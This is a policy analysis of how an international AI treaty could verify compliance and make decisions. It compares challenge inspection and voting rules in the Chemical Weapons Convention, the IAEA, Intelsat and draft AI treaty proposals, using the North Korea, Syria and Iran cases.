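The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, has an executive council of 41 governments. When a party requests a challenge inspection, the OPCW's staff check that the request is complete and start preparing. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, and only if three quarters of all its members, or 31, vote to stop it. The accuser and the accused can't take part. If both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote against the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine of them abstain or are absent.

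*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the MIRI book draft, reverses the default, so that an inspection takes place only if the council approves it. The council has 15 members, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and approval needs a majority. Eight members can therefore block an inspection by withholding their votes, and six can block it by staying away, because the council needs two thirds of its members present to decide anything. The five permanent members would need only one ally to block an inspection by staying away. The draft also sets no deadline for the vote.

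The draft report by Scher and colleagues requires consensus on a council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could block any inspection, including one on its own territory, and so could any country that joined later.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Book draft | Report draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 41 members | 15 members | United States and China at first |
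| Rule | Goes ahead unless three quarters vote against within 12 hours | Needs a majority in favour | Needs consensus in favour |
| Fewest members who can stop it | 31 | 8 by withholding votes, 6 by staying away | 1 |
| Can the accuser and the accused vote? | No | Yes | Yes, if on the council |
| Can the accused stop it alone? | No | No | Yes, if on the council |

Under both drafts, the accused state and the accuser must each approve the inspectors, which could be another obstacle. The drafts provide for lists of approved inspectors, which would help if states had to accept names in advance. But neither draft includes the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a state cannot reject a listed inspector once it knows a visit is coming.

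The drafts would get inspectors in faster than the convention does, because they require a site to be opened within 24 hours. The convention requires only 12 hours' notice before the team lands, but the host then has up to 108 hours to let it into the site. The whole process can therefore take five days, while 10,000 H100 chips could complete a forbidden training run in 2.9 days.

It is reasonable to argue that the accuser should have to win a vote, because inspectors in a data centre might see model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or military work, and a rival could request visits just to look around. The convention addresses this by letting the host shroud sensitive equipment and letting the council consider charging an abusive accuser for the inspection. Both MIRI drafts limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, a cap that the council can change. With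 that limit, the vote adds less protection against harassment than it might seem to, and it gives a guilty state's allies an easy way to help it by voting against the inspection.

Scher and colleagues chose consensus because they think neither the United States nor China would join an agreement it could not control. They rely instead on separate American and Chinese verification efforts, which each country's own intelligence services would run. Both would receive everything the agreement's technical staff collect, so each government could judge for itself whether the other was complying. But if the United States concluded that China had a hidden cluster and China vetoed the inspection, no neutral person would have seen the site, and other countries would have to decide which government to believe.

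### Why nobody has used the chemical weapons procedure

The convention's rule strongly favours the accuser, yet no state seems to have used it. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection in the first five years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) states that none has ever taken place. The OPCW's staff must still be ready for one and report any problems to the council, according to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

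By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Tucker lists three things that would affect any request for an inspection: politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return. An accuser also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, and expected a pattern of discrepancies at best.

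Practical problems may discourage governments too. Tucker's report describes a workshop at which 28 experts worked through an imaginary inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. The team needed 30 inspectors, but the two airlines flying to the country each had only ten free seats a day, and no charter or military aircraft was available. The OPCW would also have had to cut routine inspections to pay for the visit. An AI inspectorate would also have to arrange travel, and it would need people who can read training code.

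Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari offer another explanation in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They write that states don't invoke challenge inspections against a violator whose patron is a great power. This fits Syria, which Russia protected. But the chemical weapons record can't properly test the idea, because no state has faced a challenge inspection, with or without a patron.

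Another possibility is that the threat of inspection deters cheating and so never has to be carried out. Syria is strong evidence that it did not deter everyone. A week after an attack in the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. That would have tested the procedure with few drawbacks, though finding chemicals at a laboratory would not have shown who carried out the attack.

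### North Korea's waste sites, 1993

The nearest nuclear equivalent is the special inspection, which the IAEA can demand when ordinary inspections leave questions open. Its best-known use, in North Korea, began with a discrepancy at a declared site, the Yongbyon nuclear complex. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium there, on one occasion. Separated plutonium slowly produces the element americium, so the proportion of the two shows roughly when the separation took place. Samples that inspectors took at Yongbyon indicated several separations, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared.

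The missing evidence was probably in the waste from the process. American satellite photographs showed two sites near the complex that appeared to store this waste and that somebody had tried to disguise. North Korea said they were military sites with no nuclear role. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director-general, formally requested a special inspection of both. American officials showed the photographs to the agency's governing board in a closed session, and the board gave North Korea a month to comply.

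North Korea refused the special inspection and accused the agency of acting on intelligence from a hostile state. In March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspection never took place, and the agency could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had made.

Scher and colleagues cite the North Korean case as a precedent for giving inspectors national intelligence. Without the photographs, the agency would have had little idea where to look, but using them also gave North Korea grounds to call the inspectors partisan. The two rival governments in the report draft would face the same problem whenever one of them supplied the evidence against the other.

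North Korea let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors into its declared plants, then refused them access to two other sites after samples contradicted its declaration. A refusal in those circumstances is evidence of concealment, but the agency could not tell from it whether North Korea was hiding a few hundred grams of plutonium or enough for a bomb.

### Naming the attacker in Syria

Inspectors can sometimes prove that a violation occurred but not who committed it. Identifying the violator is called attribution, and a long dispute over Syria concerned whether it counts as fact-finding or judgment.

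From 2014 a team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigated reported chemical attacks in Syria, but it could say only whether an attack had taken place. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW could name those responsible, and it blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint team's mandate in the Security Council in November 2017. Britain and its allies then took the matter to a meeting of all the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the meeting voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria.

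Russia argued that the OPCW was a technical body, that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that states could not add such a power without amending the convention. This was a serious objection, because the convention does not expressly mention attribution. But Article IX tells the OPCW's Executive Council to address whether any non-compliance has occurred, and if an aircraft drops sarin on a village, the council can't do that without knowing whose aircraft it was. Russia's position would also have kept attribution in the Security Council, where Russia could protect Syria. That explains why Russia took the position, but it doesn't show that its legal argument was wrong.

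The new team's first report, published in April 2020, concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah three years earlier, in March 2017 (AFP, *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks*, 2020).

Better evidence of what Syria had concealed appeared only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW had verified the destruction of the chemical weapons Syria declared, but Assad went on using others (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at locations the new government helped them search, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons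 found in Syria*, 2026). In July the OPCW's members restored the voting rights they had taken from Syria in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

Russia was still unconvinced. According to Global Issues, the Russian delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and questioned how quickly it was assigning blame. Yet Russia has not given up on the OPCW's inspectors. It accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, which Ukraine denies, and the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported in November 2026 that Moscow expected OPCW experts to visit in 2027.

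In Syria, inspectors correctly verified the declared stockpile but for years could not confirm that it was complete. Inspectors under an AI agreement could likewise monitor every declared data centre perfectly and still miss a hidden one. They need to know where a site is before they can carry out a challenge inspection there. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, located the buildings that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. A government with spies and legal powers would do better, but a cluster large enough to finish the forbidden run in three days could still easily be hidden.

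### Whose inspectors to send

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied how arms control treaties organised inspections, using a database of 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the inspectors into three types. Most commonly, the parties inspect each other. Other treaties create a new organisation with its own inspectors, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, or borrow inspectors from an existing one.

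Treaties between two states used mutual inspection 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-state treaties. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means (a country's own satellites and other surveillance), and all seven that forbid concealment from them, appeared in two-state treaties. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

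The researchers conclude that an AI treaty with many parties should have its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing and use visits to follow up anomalies. The advice is sensible, but the data support it only weakly. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. It counts what treaty texts provide for and does not measure which inspectors caught more cheating. Several mechanisms often come from the same treaty, so they are not 99 separate decisions. The set includes fewer than 99 two-state mechanisms, so 4.9% is at most four of them, and the tenfold difference rests on a handful of cases.

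By these figures, each of the two MIRI drafts also appears to follow an established pattern. The book draft has many parties and an international agency. The report draft starts with two dominant powers and has them check each other, as Washington and Moscow did. Both drafts forbid interference with national surveillance, a rule found in the database only in two-state treaties, so the book draft would be unusual in applying it to many parties.

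Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out several differences between inspecting AI and inspecting weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection methods would also need constant revision, since AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

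Their most original proposal is to have unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. That would get around the fear of retaliation and the influence of powerful allies, but inspections would then depend heavily on an automatic alarm that is sometimes wrong.

### Unclear evidence and uncertain culprits

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, consider what a verifier should do if its evidence is ambiguous. A whistleblower may have seen only part of a project, and an odd reading from a power meter may have an innocent cause. They propose a series of increasingly severe responses:

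1. The verifier asks for clarification.
2. It investigates the suspicious site or staff more closely, for example by checking a larger sample of the computing jobs. This costs the accused time and money, which gives it a reason to keep good records.
3. It uses methods that the agreement would not normally allow. Automated tests might reveal more than a simple pass or fail, or people might examine code that only software had checked before.
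4. In extreme cases it demands that some or all of the accused party's AI clusters be switched off during the investigation.
5. The enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability. This is meant to deter a state from committing many small violations, each too unclear to punish.

Asking questions first makes sense when there is time. Baker and colleagues designed their system for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, so a week of questions would do little harm. A large cluster could reach the MIRI limits within days, so a verifier might have to ask for a pause before asking questions.

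Even clear evidence of a forbidden run may not show who was responsible. Data centres often rent chips to other companies, so the provider may have known what its customer was doing, or the customer may have lied to it. A government may also have been behind either company. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to tell these cases apart. A provider or host government should usually notice a violation on its own equipment or territory before an international body does. Suspicion falls on the party it names if it reports the violation, and on the provider or government itself if it doesn't.

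This is a useful rule of thumb, but it would be risky to treat it as proof. A provider may stay silent because its monitoring is poor. A government that backed a secret project could report the company once discovery looked likely, and so appear honest. It would therefore matter when the government made the report and what it had known beforehand. American agencies have similar difficulty showing what Beijing knew about distillation.

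Under the MIRI drafts, a government's role in a forbidden training run would affect the legal result. Each party promises not to conduct forbidden training or "permit" anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. A government that paid for the run has clearly broken this promise. A government deceived by one of its companies could fairly argue that it did not permit the run, provided it reports and halts the run once it discovers it, as both drafts require.

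### How much one alarm proves

A simple calculation shows why a verifier should be slow to treat an alarm as proof. Suppose there are 2,000 monitored data centres and 5% of them, or 100, are breaking the rules. A test catches 90% of violators but also raises a false alarm at 10% of honest sites. It will flag 90 of the 100 violators and 190 of the 1,900 honest sites, which makes 280 alarms. The chance that a flagged site is really in breach is

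90 ÷ (90 + 190) ≈ 32%.

If one site in 20 is breaking the rules and a test is right 90% of the time for both honest and violating sites, about two in three of its alarms will be false, because there are so many more honest sites to misjudge. These rates are only illustrative. Many of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe have yet to be built or stress-tested, so nobody knows their real error rates.

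Suppose a second test with the same error rates examines the 280 flagged sites and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It flags 81 of the 90 violators and 19 of the 190 honest sites. The chance that a site flagged twice is in breach is therefore 81 ÷ 100, or 81%. But 19 of the original 100 violators have now passed a test, compared with 10 after the first.

A first alarm therefore justifies closer inspection but is weak grounds for punishment. The case for a temporary pause falls between the two. If 32% of flagged sites are in violation, pausing every flagged site would interrupt about two honest operators for each violator stopped. That is worthwhile if stopping a violator prevents more than about twice the harm that a pause does to an honest operator. This may well be true when a pause means that a company loses a few days of computing while inspectors rule out a dangerous training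 run. An airstrike on the same evidence would hit an innocent site about two times out of three. Both MIRI drafts allow challenge inspections on "credible information" but do not say how likely a violation has to be.

False alarms also use up inspections. A single round of testing in a country with 200 such data centres would produce about 28 alarms, more than the 20 challenge inspections that the drafts allow there in a year. An automatic trigger would need a cheaper second check, such as rerunning a sample of the site's declared work, before inspectors travelled there.

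The jump to 81% depends on the tests being independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely, whether the site is honest or guilty. A power meter and a heat sensor probably would not be independent. If an unusual weather simulation makes the chips draw power in the same pattern as AI training, both instruments will raise a false alarm. The next table varies how often the second test repeats the first test's false alarms, and keeps the second test's detection rate at 90% in every row except the last.

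| Honest sites flagged once that the second test also flags | Chance of a breach after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent tests) | 81% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 50% | 46% |
| All, because the second test simply repeats the first | 32% |

A verifier should choose a second test that would fail for different reasons than the first, such as interviewing staff after reading a power meter. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification, which range from security features in chips to whistleblowers and national intelligence, as "largely independent". Layers that depend on people and layers that depend on hardware probably fail for different reasons when the errors are accidental. But a determined government could try to defeat several layers at once, for example by running a secret project with a small, loyal staff who also tamper with the sensors.

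Two governments can also agree on the test and still disagree about what an alarm means, because their conclusions depend on how suspicious they were beforehand. If one government thought there was a 20% chance of a violation at the site, a first alarm should raise its estimate to 69%, while a government that started at 1% should reach only 8%. A second independent alarm should raise the estimates to 95% and 45%, and both governments would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

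## Who decides: vetoes, majorities and weighted votes

Inspectors can report what they found, but a treaty body still has to make a compliance finding, which is a formal decision on whether a government broke the treaty. The same body can often change the rules, for instance by lowering the limit on training computation. Governments bargain hard over its voting rule because that rule largely determines which governments the body can rule against.

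### What each voting rule costs

A veto lets a single member block a decision. Consensus gives every member a veto, because a decision passes only if no member objects. A simple majority is more than half of the votes, and a supermajority is a larger share, usually two thirds or three quarters. In weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, for instance in proportion to what they have invested.

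A veto helps persuade powerful states to join. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which wrote the UN Charter, smaller countries opposed giving the five great powers a veto in the Security Council. Senator Tom Connally, a US delegate, told them that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and he tore up his copy to make the point. The veto stayed and all five powers joined, but the Security Council has never imposed sanctions on any of them.

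A majority can rule against a great power, which may then leave the organization. In February 1933 the Assembly of the League of Nations adopted a report rejecting Japan's justification for occupying Manchuria. The vote was 42 to 1. Japan cast the only vote against, which did not count under the League's rules because Japan was a party to the dispute. Japan announced its withdrawal from the League the next month and kept Manchuria.

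### The Baruch Plan, 1946

Governments first argued over voting rules for controlling a dangerous new technology when only the United States had the atomic bomb. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's appointed negotiator, presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once the controls were working.

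Much of this came from an earlier report by a group led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Baruch added swift penalties and a rule that no country could veto them. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. Without that rule, the Soviet Union could have broken the agreement and then vetoed its own punishment in the Security Council.

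Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each government would punish violations under its own law. He refused any weakening of the veto. The Soviet Union had reason to fear majority rule, because most UN members were then friendly to Washington, and on the twelve-member commission Moscow could usually count only on Poland.

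In December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto would not apply to the daily work of the inspection bodies, though it would still cover the Security Council's decisions on punishment. This did not satisfy Baruch. The commission endorsed the American approach by 10 votes to 0 on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's proposals, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

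Acheson thought the demand about the veto was a mistake. If a great power broke the agreement, he argued, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule. He therefore thought the demand added little protection and gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. Baruch answered that an agreement without guaranteed penalties would reward whoever was willing to cheat. The dispute over the veto may not have decided the outcome, since the Soviet Union was already building a bomb and also objected to foreign ownership and inspection of its industry.

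### How the IAEA Board ruled on Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded eleven years after Baruch's speech, separates decisions that can be vetoed from those that can't roughly where Molotov did. Its Board of Governors has 35 member countries with one vote each and no vetoes. Most decisions need a majority of the members present and voting, not counting abstentions. If the Board finds by majority vote that a country has broken its safeguards agreement (its promise to let the agency check its nuclear material), it reports the country to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

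On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance because the country had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Nineteen countries voted for the resolution, three voted against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso), eleven abstained and two did not vote. Reporting the breach to the Security Council required a second resolution, which the Board did not pass until September 2026. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), 23 countries voted for it, Russia, China and Niger voted against, eight abstained, and one could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

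Both resolutions passed easily under the Board's own rule, but they would have fared differently under others.

| Rule | Finding of June 2025 (19 for, 3 against) | Referral of September 2026 (23 for, 3 against) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting yes or no (the actual rule) | Passes; 12 needed | Passes; 14 needed |
| Majority of all 35 members | Passes by one vote; 18 needed | Passes; 18 needed |
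| Two thirds of all 35 members | Fails by five votes; 24 needed | Fails by one vote; 24 needed |
| Consensus | Fails | Fails |

An AI treaty that requires "a two-thirds majority" for a finding should specify whether that means two thirds of all members or only of those voting for or against. When many members abstain, as in 2025, the choice can reverse the result.

Iran correctly complained that the Board had adopted the 2026 resolution "nonconsensually" (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in 20*, 2026), but the agency's statute does not require consensus. Russia, China and Iran jointly stated that the referral "lacks a legal basis" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Esmaeil Baghaei, a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, blamed the alleged non-compliance on American and Israeli attacks on Iran's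 nuclear sites (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). The attacks may help to explain why Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, but they cannot explain the uranium traces, which the agency had been investigating for years before the attacks.

What happens after a finding has depended heavily on the great powers' position. When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, Russia and China voted with the majority. The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions when it did not. In 2026 Russia and China opposed the referral, and neither Geo News nor the Arms Control Association expected the Council to act.

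Nobody can tell from Iran's reaction whether a majority finding alone would make an accused country stop cooperating, because Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the vote and the United States soon joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in late June 2025, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns about safety. It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power reactor, and says it will accept wider inspections as part of a diplomatic agreement. Meanwhile, the agency cannot verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

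### A council of fifteen and a council of two

The two MIRI drafts take opposite sides in the argument of 1946. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the book draft, the 15-member council that approves challenge inspections also makes compliance findings. It consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten members whom the parties elect from across the world's regions for two-year terms. This is almost exactly the make-up of the Security Council, but without the veto. Each member has one vote, and a finding needs a majority. The draft does not specify whether that means a majority of all fifteen, which is eight votes, or of those present, which could be as few as six. On either reading, the ten elected members could find against the United States or China even if all five permanent members voted no.

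Baruch would have approved of this, but the United States and China would have the same reason to stay out that the Soviet Union had. The arrangement in the book draft would then lack the two countries where most frontier AI companies are based.

The report draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the American and Chinese council, so a finding that China had broken the agreement would need China's consent. Its articles on the council, inspections, disputes and the use of force do not require an accused member to stand aside, and neither does the book draft. A lawyer could argue that a finding is not "proactive" because it responds to a complaint, but the report draft provides no other voting rule for findings.

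There are good precedents in larger bodies for recusal, or standing aside in one's own case. In 1925 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled on how the League of Nations Council should settle the border between Turkey and Iraq, which was then under British control. It held that the Council's decision had to be unanimous but that the disputing states' votes would not count, because nobody should be the judge in their own case. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which also worked by consensus, adopted a "consensus minus one" rule in 1992 for gross violations of its commitments and used it that July to suspend Yugoslavia.

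Recusal would not work on a council made up of only the United States and China. If China had to stand aside when the United States accused it, the United States would decide the case alone. If both stood aside, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires in votes on challenge inspections, nobody would be left to vote. Adding one neutral country would leave the whole decision to that country and expose it to heavy pressure from both sides. The book draft could easily require both parties to stand aside, since thirteen members would remain and seven could decide.

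The report draft therefore creates two classes of party. If Brazil complains about a Chinese data centre, China can block the finding, but if China complains about a Brazilian one, the United States and China can rule against Brazil, which has no vote. The council may invite other parties to join its debates but not its decisions. Council members alone fund the regular budget, whereas the book draft spreads the cost across all parties.

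Scher and colleagues favor this design partly because they believe neither country would join on other terms. They also want decision-making power to reflect where power over AI already lies, and they think requiring fewer signatures makes the agreement quicker to adapt. The technical staff could act quickly, subject to a veto by any council member. Other powerful states might join the council later, and Scher and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of states to negotiations.

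They compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board, unlike the council, can rule against a member that votes no. The INF Treaty, which they also cite, is a closer precedent because each side judged the other's compliance for itself. No body could formally rule on whether the 9M729 missile violated the treaty, and the dispute ended when the United States withdrew.

The same could happen between the United States and China under the report draft. Either could veto a finding against itself, but a party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may use force as a last resort without waiting for a finding. The council then reviews whether the force was necessary and proportionate, and the country that used it can veto an unfavourable conclusion. The council could therefore be unable to establish either that a breach occurred or that the response was excessive.

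Enlarging a council that works by consensus also makes findings less likely. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of accepting a well-supported finding, independently of the others. Two members would both accept it 81% of the time, five would all accept it 59% of the time, and fifteen only 21%. Real governments do not decide independently, and an accused one is far less likely to agree, but each new member is still one more that can block a finding. Under the same assumptions, fifteen members deciding by majority would almost always reach the finding.

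An AI treaty could follow the IAEA and separate findings from penalties. A broad council would decide by majority vote whether a breach had occurred, while the United States and China would keep vetoes over sanctions and force. Even an unenforced finding could help allies decide whether to sell chips to the accused, because they could rely on a common account instead of choosing between two intelligence services. The two powers might refuse even this, since others could use a public finding to justify acting outside the treaty, but they would be conceding less than Baruch wanted from Moscow.

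### Changing the rules

If a council can't agree on a compliance finding, the treaty stays as it was, but if it can't agree on a new training limit, better algorithms gradually weaken the old one. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, developers could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. To keep permitted models from becoming more capable, the council would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²³ by then.

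Both drafts restrict the research behind these gains, so the real rate should be slower. Any remaining progress would still favour a government that wanted a looser limit, because it would only have to block each reduction in the limit.

As a partial remedy, both drafts let the director-general change a limit at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Under the report draft, either the United States or China can block that approval. The book draft gives the council 24 hours to look for consensus and then lets a majority of those present and voting decide. Neither draft specifies whether the director-general may issue the same emergency change again after it lapses.

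Scher and colleagues see an advantage in making changes difficult, because governments may come under pressure to relax the limits. The book draft is more vulnerable to that pressure. It requires a two-thirds vote of its council, ten of fifteen members, to exempt particular uses such as medical AI from the training limit, but a simple majority could raise the limit for everyone if the technical staff proposed it. With a staff proposal, a coalition too small to pass a narrow exemption could therefore pass a much broader relaxation.

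Amendments to the main text work the other way round. Under the book draft, every party must accept an amendment, or at least not reject it within 90 days if the council has recommended it, so even the smallest party has a veto. The report draft lets its council amend the agreement alone, and other parties may only make recommendations. The United States and China could therefore rewrite every other member's obligations. States can accept such a power in advance by joining, but few have accepted one so broad. The IAEA's statute falls between the two drafts. Two thirds of the members can adopt an amendment that binds everyone, but a member unwilling to accept it may leave.

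### How Intelsat weighted its votes

Members of an international body need not have equal votes. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) uses Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, as its main precedent for weighted voting. The United States, which led in satellite technology, avoided negotiating through the UN partly because it expected developing countries there to demand one vote per nation.

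Members' votes followed their expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. The formula also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion as they joined. This guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. (Other accounts put its initial share at 61%, which fits the guarantee better, since 83% of 61 is 50.6.)

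The United States held a majority of the votes, but on fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. European members could therefore delay a launch, but they could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States.

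This falling threshold gives a minority time to persuade the others but makes it harder for that minority to block a decision permanently. It would suit an AI body that had to decide quickly, though the 60-day period would need to be much shorter. Intelsat's members seldom needed the rule because they made most decisions unanimously.

The 1964 Intelsat arrangements were temporary because European governments expected their technology to improve and insisted on renegotiating later, from a stronger position. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40% regardless of use and gave every country one vote in a new assembly, while a board with weighted votes supervised the business. Management passed from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself by 1979. The United States had expected to lose influence, but in return it had obtained a quick agreement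 and control over the early choices, including the type of satellite.

### Forethought's vote shares for an AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to a jointly owned AGI developer. The proposal has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would vote in proportion to their ownership shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them, an average of just under 2% each.

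Another 10% is for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained models above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission or taken aggressive action against its members. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries may vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that builds the AGI, limiting the goals its builders may give it, deciding when to deploy a model, determining whether a country is in good standing, and enforcing the project's agreements. If every share carried a vote, the United States would have 52% and need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. The other founders' 15 points would be just enough.

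That calculation changes if some shares do not vote. Suppose companies buy the whole 23%. If the project leaves their shares out of the count, 77 points remain, and the American share becomes

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%,

which is more than two thirds. The United States could then take every major decision alone. Twenty-two points are enough to produce this result, because 52 is exactly two thirds of 78.

The problem may exist from the first day, before any company buys a share. The 23% goes on sale in stages, and unsold shares presumably have no votes. The 10% for countries in good standing may not have votes either. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit that only members receive, which suggests that non-members' shares carry profits but no votes.

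| Shares left out of the count | Points that count | American share | Can the United States pass the two-thirds test alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0% | No, it needs 14.7 more points |
| 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No, it needs 8 more points |
| 23% unsold or held by companies | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

Under Forethought's summary of the proposal, major decisions need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the votes. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five of the others, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty text in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. If negotiators copied the appendix, the allies could lose their say over the decisions on which Forethought most wants to constrain the United States.

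Drafters could fix this by restoring the founders' test or by keeping non-voting shares in the total when they calculate two thirds. The gap is probably an oversight, since Forethought calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

Neither fix would let the other members rule against the United States. Enforcement needs two thirds of the votes, and the other members hold at most 48% of the shares. The United States can therefore use its 52% share to veto any finding that it is in breach. Forethought relies partly on physical checks, such as kill switches in the data centres, to stop the United States from taking over the project.

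### The case for an American majority

Forethought's argument for giving one country so much power has four premises:

1. A project overseen by several governments is safer than an American government project, because the members can check one another and make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely.
2. The project cannot succeed without the United States, which leads in AI and could try to build AGI alone.
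3. The United States will join only if it keeps most of the control it would have had alone.
4. Supermajorities on major decisions still give the allies meaningful influence.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a project with an American majority is the best arrangement that could realistically happen, but concedes that the proposed membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

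States outside the founding group could accept the first premise and still object. The founders are all American allies or close partners. Their checks on one another might prevent the United States from misusing AGI against Canada or Japan, but would offer less protection to a country that all nine regard as hostile. Forethought accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate, but expects it to be harder to achieve, to require more concessions to authoritarian governments and to risk deadlock in the Security Council.

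The second and third premises are strong if the United States can act without its allies, but Forethought's own account gives reasons to doubt that it can. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips. Forethought notes that the United States depends on its allies far more for AI than it did for satellites, and suggests that they could threaten to withhold equipment. Those allies might bargain for something closer to the 40% cap of 1973. Taiwan has similar leverage, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

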